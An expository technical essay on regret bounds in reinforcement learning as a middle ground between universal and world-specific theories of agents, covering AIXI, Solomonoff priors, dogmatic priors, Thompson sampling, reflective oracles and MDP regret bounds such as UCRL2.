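# Regret bounds over restricted hypothesis classes as a middle ground between universal and world-specific agents

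## How general a theory of agents should be, and what a regret bound measures

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes actions, receives observations in return and prefers some outcomes to others. Chess programs, animals and trading firms are all agents. A theory of agents is meant to explain what it takes to act well. How well an agent acts depends on its environment, so the theory has to specify which environments it covers. It can cover every environment that a computer could simulate, or only the world that agents actually live in.

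An approach between universal and world-specific agents comes from learning theory, the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies how much data a learner needs. Researchers choose a broad but limited class of possible environments and try to prove a regret bound, which is a limit on how much reward an agent loses by not knowing at the start which of these environments it is in. The independent researcher Vanessa Kosoy is the main advocate of this approach as a general theory of agents.

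### The dispute over generality

The best-known case for full generality is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They write that the space of environments "should be as large as possible", and include every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate. An agent's score is its expected reward summed over all of these, with more weight on the simpler ones. The idealised agent AIXI, which no computer can run, attains the maximum score.

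Legg and Hutter's best reason for a general definition is that narrower ones measure something other than intelligence. Memory and mental arithmetic once looked like signs of intelligence and are now trivial for machines. IBM's Deep Blue played superb chess, but if someone had changed the rules, it would have been useless until engineers reworked it, while Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable opponent. Legg and Hutter's measure ranks Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. That ranking seems right if "intelligence" is meant to refer to adaptability.

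On the other side, *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) questions whether even humans are truly general and argues that AI should specialise. Co-author Yann LeCun had already said that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had called him "just plain incorrect" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*, 2025).

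The best argument on this side is that the capable agents we know of owe much of their capability to a fit with their surroundings, so a theory that averages over worlds no one will ever encounter may leave out what makes them work. Legg and Hutter come close to conceding this when they note that much of the human brain serves the human senses, and leave open whether a human would score much higher on their measure of intelligence than some machine-learning algorithms. If the measure might rank people below the learning algorithms of 2007, it is fair to doubt that it measures what matters here. Sceptics of formal theories go further and compare intelligence with evolutionary fitness, which is real and useful but depends on so many details of organism and habitat that no short equation will capture it.

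Neither side is purely universal or purely specific. David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem implies, roughly, that no strategy beats any other when performance is averaged evenly over all possible problems. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to them because they do not average evenly. The reply is correct, but their uneven weighting is itself an assumption about which worlds deserve attention. Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. This requires success across a whole class of tasks, though nobody has written down which tasks the class contains.

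### A guarantee that could serve as a definition

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which dates from 2018, takes a middle position. It seeks performance guarantees that are strong and general enough to serve together as a definition of intelligence. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. For example, "never do worse than random play" is general but far too weak, while "play perfect chess" is as strong as possible but covers only one game.

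In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy called the broadest generality the correct level of abstraction for a theory of agents, partly because nobody knows which algorithms will lead to human-level AI and partly because the theory should cover humans too. But the same interview gives a good reason not to cover all environments. Theorems show that, for arbitrary data, training a neural network can be intractable even when the network could express exactly the right model. In practice, training often succeeds on text, sound and images. Kosoy infers that the world has some general property that makes it learnable, perhaps that things consist of parts and that processes on different scales of space and time largely decouple. Nobody has a mathematical description of that property yet. The success of deep learning is decent evidence that a suitable restricted class exists, but weaker evidence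 that the class has a short definition.

A mathematical theory of agents bears fairly directly on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) argues that such a theory would let researchers prove a design aligned within a model, leaving the model's assumptions as the remaining source of doubt. It also argues that experiments without a theory are a poor basis for predicting how new kinds of system will behave. Steven Byrnes explains in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* that a guarantee of a high score becomes a guarantee of safety when the objective rules out the harm in question.

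Byrnes, who prefers to start from a particular algorithm such as the brain's, doubts that anyone can prove a regret bound before ruling out the dangerous failures. He expects powerful systems to refine their own models of the world by planning and reflection. Kosoy answered that a regret bound is a standard for an algorithm to meet, not a strong claim about what goes on inside it. This clarifies what a bound is but leaves open whether anyone can prove one for systems that refine their own models.

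### Environments, policies and what an agent knows

The formal setting is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward. In each round $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. An environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, given the history so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing the next action based on that history, possibly at random.

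Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which the player wins a round by correctly guessing how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds. If the coins are heavily biased, a policy that counts heads and adjusts its guess will do better.

To compare policies one has to add up rewards over time. With a horizon of $T$ rounds, the value of a policy is its expected total reward:

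$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(T)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right]$$

The alternative is to let the interaction run forever and multiply the reward of each successive round by another factor of $\gamma$, a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 if it is ten rounds away and about 0.004 if it is a hundred rounds away. Such an agent looks roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20, rounds ahead, so moving $\gamma$ towards 1 has the same effect as lengthening the horizon.

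Most results concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), environments in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) proves that every environment becomes an MDP if one treats each complete history as a state, so requiring an MDP is a weak restriction by itself. Having few states helps an agent learn because it can return to them, but when each state is a complete history, no state occurs twice.

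An agent that does not know its environment has a hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$, the set of environments it might be in. A prior $\zeta$ gives each environment a probability before any evidence, and Bayes' rule updates these probabilities after each observation. Averaging the environments, weighted by these probabilities, gives a single mixture environment, and a policy is Bayes-optimal if it has the highest expected reward there. Such a policy explores without a separate instruction to explore, because information that improves later choices raises expected reward.

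All this works best when the true environment belongs to $\mathcal{H}$, which is called the realizable setting. This is rarely true for an agent in the physical world. The world contains the computer on which the agent runs, and it may contain other agents that are just as complex. If Alice tries to model Bob exactly while Bob does the same to Alice, the simulation never ends. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory of Kosoy and Alexander Appel, addresses this problem by using hypotheses called laws, which describe only part of the environment.

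### Regret and learnability

Regret compares what the agent expects to earn with what it could have expected had it known the environment from the start:

$$\mathrm{Reg}_{\mu}(\pi,T)=\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi'}_{\mu}(T)-V^{\pi}_{\mu}(T)$$

Regret measures how much reward an agent loses by not knowing its environment, compared with the best policy for that environment. Even the best policy can often be wrong. A player who guesses the number of heads in two fair coin tosses does best by always guessing one, and so has no regret despite being wrong half the time. Regret also doesn't measure how complex an environment is. Legg and Hutter describe an intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so every policy has zero regret even though nobody could predict the environment. Regret doesn't account for computing time, which a separate analysis has to limit.

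A regret bound is a function $f$ with $\mathrm{Reg}_{\mu}(\pi_T,T)\le f(T)$ for every $\mu$ in $\mathcal{H}$, where $\pi_T$ is the policy the agent uses when the horizon is $T$. The function often also depends on other quantities, such as the number of states. Since rewards never exceed 1, regret never exceeds $T$. A bound that grows in proportion to $T$ is therefore compatible with learning nothing, and the interesting bounds grow more slowly. If $f(T)=\sqrt{T}$, regret is at most 100 after 10,000 rounds and at most 1,000 after a million, so the bound on average regret per round falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

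The class $\mathcal{H}$ is learnable if one family of policies $\{\pi_T\}$ satisfies

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{\mathrm{Reg}_{\mu}(\pi_T,T)}{T}=0\quad\text{for every }\mu\in\mathcal{H}.$$

A single family of policies has to be chosen first, and it then has to succeed in every environment in the class. A class with one environment is trivially learnable, by the optimal policy for that environment. Even two environments can be too many if they contain traps, which are actions that permanently lose much of the available value. Learnability is also a weaker guarantee than a regret bound, because the loss may shrink at very different speeds in different environments, and the definition doesn't limit how slow the slowest can be.

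### Two slot machines

Suppose one slot machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, and otherwise they pay nothing. The learner does not know which is which. It tries each machine 50 times and then stays with the one that has paid more often, tossing a coin if they tie.

Over 1,000 rounds, the best policy has an expected total reward of 600. The learner's trial phase includes 50 rounds on the worse machine, at an expected loss of 0.2 each, or 10 in total. With a probability of about 2.2 per cent, the worse machine does better in the trials, or ties and wins the coin toss, and the learner then loses an expected $900\times0.2=180$ over the remaining 900 rounds. The total expected regret is about $10+0.022\times180$, or 14. That is an average of 0.014 per round, compared with 0.1 for someone who picks a machine at random every time.

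As the horizon grows, the cost of the trials spreads over more rounds and the average falls. With a fixed number of trials, however, it does not fall to zero, because the 2.2 per cent chance of settling on the wrong machine never goes away. The learner has to test for longer when more is at stake:

| Horizon | Trials of each machine | Chance of keeping the worse one | Regret | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
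| 1,000 | 50 | 2.2% | 14 | 0.014 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 2.2% | 53 | 0.0053 |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 2.2% | about 4,400 | 0.0044 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.2% | 24 | 0.0024 |
| 1,000,000 | 250 | 0.0003% | 51 | 0.00005 |

With a test phase of 50 trials, average regret can never drop below about 0.0044. If the test phase instead lengthens with the horizon, a thousandfold increase in $T$ raises total regret from 14 to only 51. This is why learnability is defined for a family of policies, one for each horizon.

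### Every member, or the average

The learner's regret is still 14 if the two machines are swapped, so it has a guarantee for each of the two environments. Statisticians call this kind of guarantee frequentist. A Bayesian standard instead averages regret over the prior.

Suppose the prior gives probability 0.99 to the left machine being better. A policy that always plays left has zero regret if the left machine is better, and a regret of 200 over 1,000 rounds if the right one is. Its average regret under the prior is $0.01\times200=2$, so it easily beats the careful learner by the Bayesian standard. But if the right machine is better, the policy's regret keeps growing for as long as the game lasts.

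The Bayes-optimal policy also starts on the left machine but switches more readily. Each loss on the left machine divides the odds in its favour by 1.5, and each win multiplies them by 1.5, so odds of 99 to 1 shift to favour the right machine once losses outnumber wins by 12. If the right machine is better, the policy spends about 70 rounds on the left one, including some returns after switching, and its regret is about 14 however long the game lasts.

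So here good performance on average brings a guarantee for each member, and the *Introduction* proves that this holds quite widely. If a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member positive probability, then the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. Since the class is learnable, some family of policies learns it, and that family's regret per round, averaged over the prior, tends to zero. The Bayes-optimal policies minimize this average, so theirs tends to zero as well. The average contains the term $\zeta(\mu)\,\mathrm{Reg}_{\mu}/T$ for each member $\mu$, so regret per round in $\mu$ is at most the average divided by $\zeta(\mu)$. For a hypothesis with a prior probability of $2^{-20}$, this division multiplies the bound by about a million. If the class isn't learnable, a Bayes-optimal policy still exists, but the proof doesn't bound its regret in any particular environment.

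Kosoy wants the stronger guarantee for reasons that go back to what learning is. To have learned a fact, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, is to behave optimally given that fact, so a theory of guarantees for each hypothesis is a theory of what agents can learn and how much data they need for it. If an AI system is to learn human values, for instance, somebody ought to know whether it can do so in a practical amount of time. Besides, there is only one universe to observe, and a high average over an ensemble of possible ones does not explain success in this one. (Kosoy also appeals to the success of humans far from the conditions in which they evolved.)

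A Bayesian can reply that an agent only needs a prior that suits our world, and that evolution or an engineer can supply it. Successful agents may well come about this way. But this reply doesn't explain why the prior fits the world, and it amounts to the world-specific position because it offers no guarantee for worlds that the prior treats as unlikely.

The value of a regret bound thus depends mostly on the choice of hypothesis class. A class should be judged by what anyone can prove over it, and at what rate, and by whether it contains, or at least truthfully describes, anything like our world. Adding environments to a class can only help it cover our world, but can only make bounds harder to prove.

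## The class of all computable environments

The broadest class that researchers have studied in detail contains every environment that a computer program can describe. Legg and Hutter define their measure of intelligence over this class, but the class is too broad for any useful regret bound. AIXI, the best-known agent for this class, is still exactly defined and is optimal in a limited sense.

### How AIXI chooses an action

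Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000. Its definition starts from a universal machine, a computer that can run any program written for any other computer, given a suitable translator. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ of an environment $\nu$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\nu$ on this machine. The Solomonoff prior gives $\nu$ the weight $2^{-K(\nu)}$, so an environment with a complexity of 100 bits has 1,024 times the weight of one with a complexity of 110 bits. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) motivates this rule with Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, and Epicurus' principle of keeping every hypothesis that fits the observations.

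Adding up all the environments with these weights gives the mixture

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})=\sum_{\nu}2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}),$$

where $e_k$ is the observation and reward in round $k$, and $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ is the probability of receiving $e_{1:t}$ in $\nu$ after the actions $a_{1:t}$. As the agent gains experience, Bayes' rule shifts weight towards the environments that predicted it best. Suppose the environment with the 110-bit program gives each observation twice the probability that its 100-bit rival does. After ten rounds, the two have equal weight.

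The last step is planning. With a horizon of $T$ rounds, AIXI takes the action

$$a_t=\arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_T}\sum_{e_T}(r_t+\dots+r_T)\;\xi(e_{1:T}\,\|\,a_{1:T}).$$

The formula works backwards, finding the best last action for every history that could lead up to it, then the best action before that, and so on to the present. With two actions and two possible observations per round, looking 20 rounds ahead involves about a trillion histories. No program can compute $\xi$ exactly, so a faster computer would not be enough.

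AIXI is defined to maximise expected reward averaged over the whole class, so *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the upper limit of the Legg-Hutter score. But an agent can have a good average and still fail completely in any one complicated environment. An environment with a 50-bit program has a weight of about $10^{-15}$, so an agent that earned nothing there would lose at most that much from its average reward per round. AIXI learns to predict the results of the policy it follows, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that it does not in general learn what would have happened if it had acted otherwise.

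### Two buttons

Two very simple environments are enough to make the class unlearnable. In both, the agent presses one of two buttons in the first round, and its later actions have no effect. In environment $L$, every round gives a reward of 1 if the agent pressed the left button and 0 if it pressed the right. In environment $R$, the rewards are swapped.

Take any policy for a horizon of $T$ rounds, and let $p$ be the probability that it presses the left button. The best policy for each environment earns $T$, so

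$$\mathrm{Reg}_L=(1-p)\,T,\qquad \mathrm{Reg}_R=p\,T.$$

The two regrets add up to $T$, so every policy has an average regret of at least 1/2 per round in one of the two environments, however long the horizon. The class is therefore not learnable. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of exactly 1/2 in each environment, while a deterministic agent such as AIXI has a regret of $T$ in one of them.

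Both environments have short programs, so the proof also applies to much smaller classes than this one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses essentially the same pair to explain why AIXI satisfies no regret bound. Mistakes with the slot machines in the previous section were less harmful, because pulling the wrong one lost the learner 0.2 and it could switch afterwards.

If $L$ and $R$ have equal prior probability, every policy has an expected reward of $T/2$, so all policies are Bayes-optimal and the Bayesian standard cannot be used to choose between them.

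### Disasters that the agent never tests

When the prior is not symmetrical, AIXI does have a preference, and may keep it forever. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.4 every round. The first pull of a second lever ends all reward with probability $q$, and otherwise brings a reward of 1 every round from then on. Pulling the second lever is worthwhile only if $1-q$ exceeds 0.4. If the agent's prior puts $q$ at 0.7, the agent stays with the first lever and never revises its estimate of $q$, because only pulling the second lever could provide evidence.

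In Bayesian paranoia, an agent never tests an action, even a harmless one, because its prior gives enough weight to the hypothesis that the action leads to disaster. A longer horizon doesn't solve this, because although losing a few rounds of reward to a test matters less, the loss from a permanent disaster grows with the horizon.

The universal class contains a hypothesis of this kind for every computable policy. In Leike and Hutter's construction, an environment $\nu$ behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows some chosen policy $\pi$, and pays 0 forever after the first deviation. They then form a new mixture

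$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi,$$

which is still a legitimate universal prior because every environment keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, both components make the same predictions, so no observation can change the odds between them. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the odds stay at 10 to 1 in favour of disaster. Deviating is then worth at most 1/11 of the maximum reward, and AIXI follows $\pi$ whenever it expects more than a tenth of the maximum from doing so.

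Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right and the others wrong, an AIXI with the matching prior earns 1/3 per round on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. The problem is that this agent's caution comes entirely from its prior, and it never collects the evidence that might correct that prior. Caution itself is not a fault, since some untested actions in the real world are fatal.

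### The choice of universal machine

The weight of each disaster hypothesis depends on the universal machine, since a program that is long on one machine can be short on another. For pure prediction, the choice of machine matters little, because changing it alters Kolmogorov complexity by at most the length of a program that translates between the two machines, which adds only a constant to the bound on the number of errors. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* concludes that Solomonoff's method of prediction succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine.

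The reassurance in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) does not extend to agents that act. Leike and Hutter proved that for some choices of machine, AIXI's Legg-Hutter score, measured on the original machine, is arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. They also proved that for any computable policy, even one that never does anything, some machine puts its score arbitrarily close to the highest possible. Another machine they describe scrambles the agent's actions with a random string before the environment receives them. Averaged over all such strings, every action has the same consequences, so an agent with a fixed lifetime has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

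Nobody has found a satisfactory rule for excluding these machines, although they look contrived. One possible rule would require short translators to and from some reference machine. For $\varepsilon=1/1000$, however, the dogmatic machine needs only 10 extra bits to run the original machine's programs, and the translator in the other direction is also fairly short if $\pi$ is simple. The choice of reference machine is also arbitrary.

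*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that two defences of the universal prior are incompatible. One is that enough data will outweigh the choice of machine, and the other is that computable approximations make up for the prior being uncomputable. The paper argues that they conflict because no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the exact prior.

Pareto optimality also fails to distinguish AIXI from other policies. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, proved that Bayes-optimal policies always have this property, but Leike and Hutter showed that every policy has it over the class of all computable environments.

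The proof that every policy $\pi$ is Pareto optimal resembles the two-button argument. If another policy does better than $\pi$ in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action, and 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ there, so it is not at least as good as $\pi$ in every environment. Pareto optimality therefore gives no reason to prefer AIXI to an agent that always presses the same button.

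### What an agent can still achieve

Hutter's 2002 paper also proves a more useful result, discussed in the previous section, that Bayes-optimal policies learn any countable class that is learnable. Hutter calls such policies self-optimising. The result doesn't help with the class of all computable environments, but it applies to MDPs in which some policy visits every state infinitely often.

For these, Hutter sketches a policy that acts at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and then follows the best policy for its estimated model. The estimation error and the fraction of rounds spent exploring are both roughly $T^{-1/3}$, so regret per round also shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$. With a million rounds, the policy explores for about 10,000, and exploration and estimation error each cause a loss of around 1 per cent, up to constants that depend on the environment. If the class is finite, the Bayes-optimal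 policy achieves at least this rate.

Thompson sampling, a different policy, gives a guarantee for the full class. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) studies an agent that draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs. The agent follows the best policy for that environment for about as many rounds as its discounting makes it look ahead, then draws again. This overcomes a dogmatic prior. With the odds of 10 to 1 above, each draw has a 1 in 11 chance of not picking the disaster hypothesis, so the agent will eventually test an action it would otherwise avoid. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling for the same reason.

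In every environment of a countable class, the expected gap between the value of Thompson sampling and the best value still attainable tends to zero. Because the comparison is only with what is still attainable, an agent that presses a button that leaves it unable to earn more than 0 counts as optimal from then on. Leike and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, in case one contains a hidden treasure.

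To bound regret, they need the environment to be recoverable:

$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_\mu}_{\mu}\!\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\right]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\!\left[V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\right]\right|\to 0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty.$$

Here $V^*_\mu(h_{<t})$ is the best discounted value attainable after the history $h_{<t}$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition compares an expert who has been in charge from the start with one who takes over from the worst possible policy at time $t$. The difference between the values they can attain from then on must shrink to 0 as $t$ grows. In the two-button environments it remains 1.

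The theorem also requires every round to have positive discount weight, the weights never to increase, and the number of rounds the agent looks ahead to grow more slowly than the time that has passed. Ordinary discounting by a constant factor meets these conditions but makes recoverability very hard to satisfy. For example, if the agent always looks 20 rounds ahead, recoverability requires mistakes to become ever quicker to repair. With the weights $e^{-\sqrt t}/\sqrt t$, the number of rounds the agent looks ahead grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt t$, and every communicating environment with finitely many states is then recoverable, even if the agent observes only part of the state.

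Under these conditions, Thompson sampling has regret that grows more slowly than $T$, so the recoverable computable environments form a very large learnable class. The result doesn't give a rate, and Leike and colleagues think that concrete rates are probably impossible at this level of generality.

Thompson sampling can also explore too much. For example, a class might contain 1,000 possible environments with the same 1,001 levers. The first lever always gives a reward of 0.99, a different one of the others gives 1 in each environment, and the rest give nothing. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that stays with the first lever has a regret of 10, while Thompson sampling searches for the best lever and has a regret of about 500.

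### Worlds that contain another AIXI

The class of all computable environments is too large to learn, yet it doesn't include every environment AIXI might face. AIXI is uncomputable, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is generally uncomputable too. If two AIXIs play a game, each faces an environment outside its own hypothesis class, and theorems that assume realizability don't apply. The difficulty of giving each agent a prior that includes the other is called the grain-of-truth problem.

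The obvious way to enlarge the class, letting every program consult an oracle (an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle), does not help. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the best predictor for the enlarged class is uncomputable even with that oracle. A stronger oracle makes this predictor computable, but the class that the stronger oracle defines has the same problem.

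A reflective oracle avoids the regress by answering some questions at random. It takes questions of the form "After this history, does program $A$ output 1 with probability greater than $p$?", where $A$ can consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than $p$ and no if it is smaller, but may answer at random if it equals $p$.

Suppose a program queries a reflective oracle about whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case. Reflective oracles exist, and computable approximations converge to some of them,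 though with no guarantee of how quickly. With such an oracle, the best predictor for the class belongs to the class.

Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used reflective oracles to address the grain-of-truth problem. Kosoy objects in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that many reflective oracles exist and the solution works only if all the agents use the same one, as if someone had coordinated their designs in advance.

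Agents that use different reflective oracles can wrongly predict each other's behavior. For example, suppose two programs each query an oracle about whether the other is more likely than not to output 1, then output 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. One reflective oracle can consistently have both output 1, and another can have both output 0. If the programs use different oracles, each oracle can confidently predict matching outputs, and both predictions can be wrong. Sharing an oracle is a reasonable assumption for copies of one system, but much less so for agents with separate origins.

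### Patterns in an unpredictable sequence

The universal approach works best for prediction, where there are no traps because a wrong guess does not change what comes next. If a $k$-bit program generates a sequence, the probabilities that Solomonoff's predictor assigns to the wrong bits add up to at most $k\ln 2$ plus a constant, even if the sequence is infinite. For a 100-bit program, the bound is about 69 plus the constant.

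This bound assumes that a program generates the whole sequence. If every even bit is 0 but the odd bits follow no computable rule, not even a probabilistic one, then no hypothesis in the class describes the source. Classification raises a similar problem. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) gives the example of telling black-and-white films from colour films. The rule is simple, but any realistic model of which films will turn up is likely to be complex.

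Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, proved that a slightly modified Solomonoff predictor learns such patterns anyway. The modification rescales the probabilities of 0 and 1 so that they add up to 1. In the original version they add up to less, because some programs stop producing output. Suppose a computable rule looks at the bits so far and either predicts the next one or abstains. If the rule predicts infinitely often and is never wrong, the rescaled predictor's probability for the correct bit tends to 1 on the bits the rule predicts. So if every even bit is 0, the predictor learns this, whatever the odd bits are. Without rescaling, this probability can fail to tend to 1 even when each even bit repeats the bit before it.

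The 2011 proof relies on a result from a private communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could find no public version of it. They prove convergence by a different method for patterns that a program can check, and they also obtain rates. The sum of the errors, each raised to a power greater than 1, is finite, but their bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. Without the powers, the sum can be infinite, even for the pattern in which every even-numbered bit is 0. This happens only for sequences of odd-numbered bits that no computable random source produces with positive probability. If the predictor treats the odd-numbered bits as inputs that it does not have to predict, as AIXI does with its own actions, the total error is again at most $k\ln 2$ plus a constant.

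Lattimore and colleagues left open what happens when the pattern is probabilistic, for example when every even bit is 0 with probability 0.9. Kusum has answered this question for a predictor with a reflective oracle, but it remains open for the ordinary predictor.

Kusum's proof compares the predictor with a hybrid hypothesis that follows the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's forecasts everywhere else. With a reflective oracle, the hybrid belongs to the hypothesis class, so the length of its description limits its advantage over the predictor. The argument doesn't work for the ordinary predictor because that predictor's forecasts are uncomputable.

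The result also covers rules that only confine a probability to a range, such as "between 0.8 and 0.9". If $d_t$ is the distance between the forecast and the permitted range in round $t$, then

$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}d_t^2\right]\le (K+C)\ln 2,$$

where $K$ is the length of the rule's description and $C$ is a constant. If $K+C$ is 100, the forecast is expected to miss the range by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times, however long the sequence.

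Such a rule is a partial description of its source, much like the laws of infra-Bayesianism, and the bound holds no matter how the rest of the sequence arises. But the bound applies only to prediction errors, so it does not cover an agent whose actions affect what happens next and who may therefore have only one chance to choose correctly.

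## Bandits and finite environments without irreversible mistakes

No policy has low regret in both two-button environments, so a useful regret bound needs a class that contains no such pair. The strongest bounds hold for much smaller classes, where the agent can recover from every mistake.

The simplest of these environments are bandits, in which each observation and reward depends only on the latest action, as with the two slot machines in the first section. If the better of two machines pays $g$ more per round, a good learner's regret grows in proportion to $\log T/g$. When $g$ is tiny, the learner needs a long time to tell the machines apart, but its regret is at most $gT$ even if it always picks the worse one. Regret over $T$ rounds is therefore largest when $g$ is around $1/\sqrt T$, where it is about $\sqrt T$. With $n$ machines, the worst-case regret is about $\sqrt{nT}$, up to logarithmic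 factors.

### Optimism under uncertainty

In an MDP, unlike a bandit, a mistake can leave the agent in a bad state that takes time to escape. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, measure this time by the diameter

$$D=\max_{s\neq s'}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\text{steps from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ under } \pi\right].$$

In a row of ten rooms where each attempt to move to the next room succeeds half the time, the diameter is 18. A finite MDP is communicating exactly when its diameter is finite.

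Their algorithm, UCRL2, follows the principle of optimism: the agent behaves as if it were in the best environment that its data still allow. If that belief is correct, the agent earns as much as possible. If it is wrong, the agent visits the places where it expected too much, and the new data correct it. UCRL2 knows the lists of states and actions but none of the probabilities, and it repeats four steps:

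1. For each pair of a state and an action, it computes the average reward so far and how often each next state followed.
2. It puts a margin of error around each estimate. The margin shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of times the agent has tried the pair. Every MDP within all the margins counts as plausible.
3. It finds the plausible MDP with the highest attainable average reward, together with a nearly optimal policy for it. To do this it plans as though the agent could choose the transition probabilities too, within the margins.
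4. It follows that policy until the number of visits to some pair has doubled, and then returns to the first step.

The proof rests on one observation. As long as the true MDP is plausible, the optimistic estimate of the attainable reward is at least as high as the truth (apart from a small planning error), so the agent loses no more than the amount by which it overestimates its own policy. Each overestimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Added up over $T$ rounds and all the pairs of $S$ states and $A$ actions, these errors come to about $\sqrt{SAT}$. An error about where an action leads can cost up to $D$, and estimating the probabilities of $S$ possible next states adds a factor of $\sqrt S$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is

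$$\mathrm{Reg}(T)\le 34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}.$$

Regret here is $T$ times the best long-run average reward minus the agent's total reward. It differs from regret as defined in the first section by at most order $D$.

With ten states, ten actions, a diameter of 20 and $\delta=0.01$, the bound stays above $T$ for the first 13 billion rounds, and so guarantees nothing during them. The guaranteed average regret falls to 0.1 only after about 1.5 trillion rounds. That is very slow for an environment with ten states, though the algorithm may well learn much faster than the bound guarantees.

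### How far the bound can improve

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ in some MDP of the given size and diameter. In the same ten-state example, this is about 76,000 after 13 billion rounds. Most of the gap between the two figures comes from the constants, but the formulas also differ by a factor of $\sqrt{DS}$, which researchers spent more than a decade working to remove.

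*Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (Boone and Zhang, 2024) presents the first efficient algorithm that closes the gap without advance information about the environment. Its bound also replaces the diameter with the span, the largest difference in long-run total reward between starting in one state and starting in another. The span never exceeds the diameter and can be far smaller, since a distant state does not matter if nothing valuable depends on reaching it. The bound has the form $\sqrt{\text{span}\times SAT}$ plus a term that grows like $T^{9/20}$. The second term grows more slowly but has a large coefficient. With a span of 20 in the ten-state example, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it remains larger until $T$ reaches about $10^{73}$. The result therefore settles how regret grows in the limit but has little bearing on any horizon an agent could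 reach.

These bounds hold for the worst MDP of a given size. For one fixed MDP, regret can grow like $\log T$, as it does for two slot machines with a fixed gap. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, proved that if a learner's regret grows more slowly than any positive power of $T$ in every communicating MDP, then its regret in each such MDP $M$ is at least about $K(M)\log T$. The constant $K(M)$ is the least regret, as a multiple of $\log T$, that a learner must incur to rule out every MDP that has different optimal policies but matches $M$ on the states and actions that $M$'s optimal policies keep returning to. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, gave an algorithm that attains this constant in every communicating MDP. One difficulty was that $K(M)$ can jump when $M$ changes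 slightly, so an agent with nearly perfect estimates of the probabilities could still badly misjudge how much it must explore.

### Hidden states

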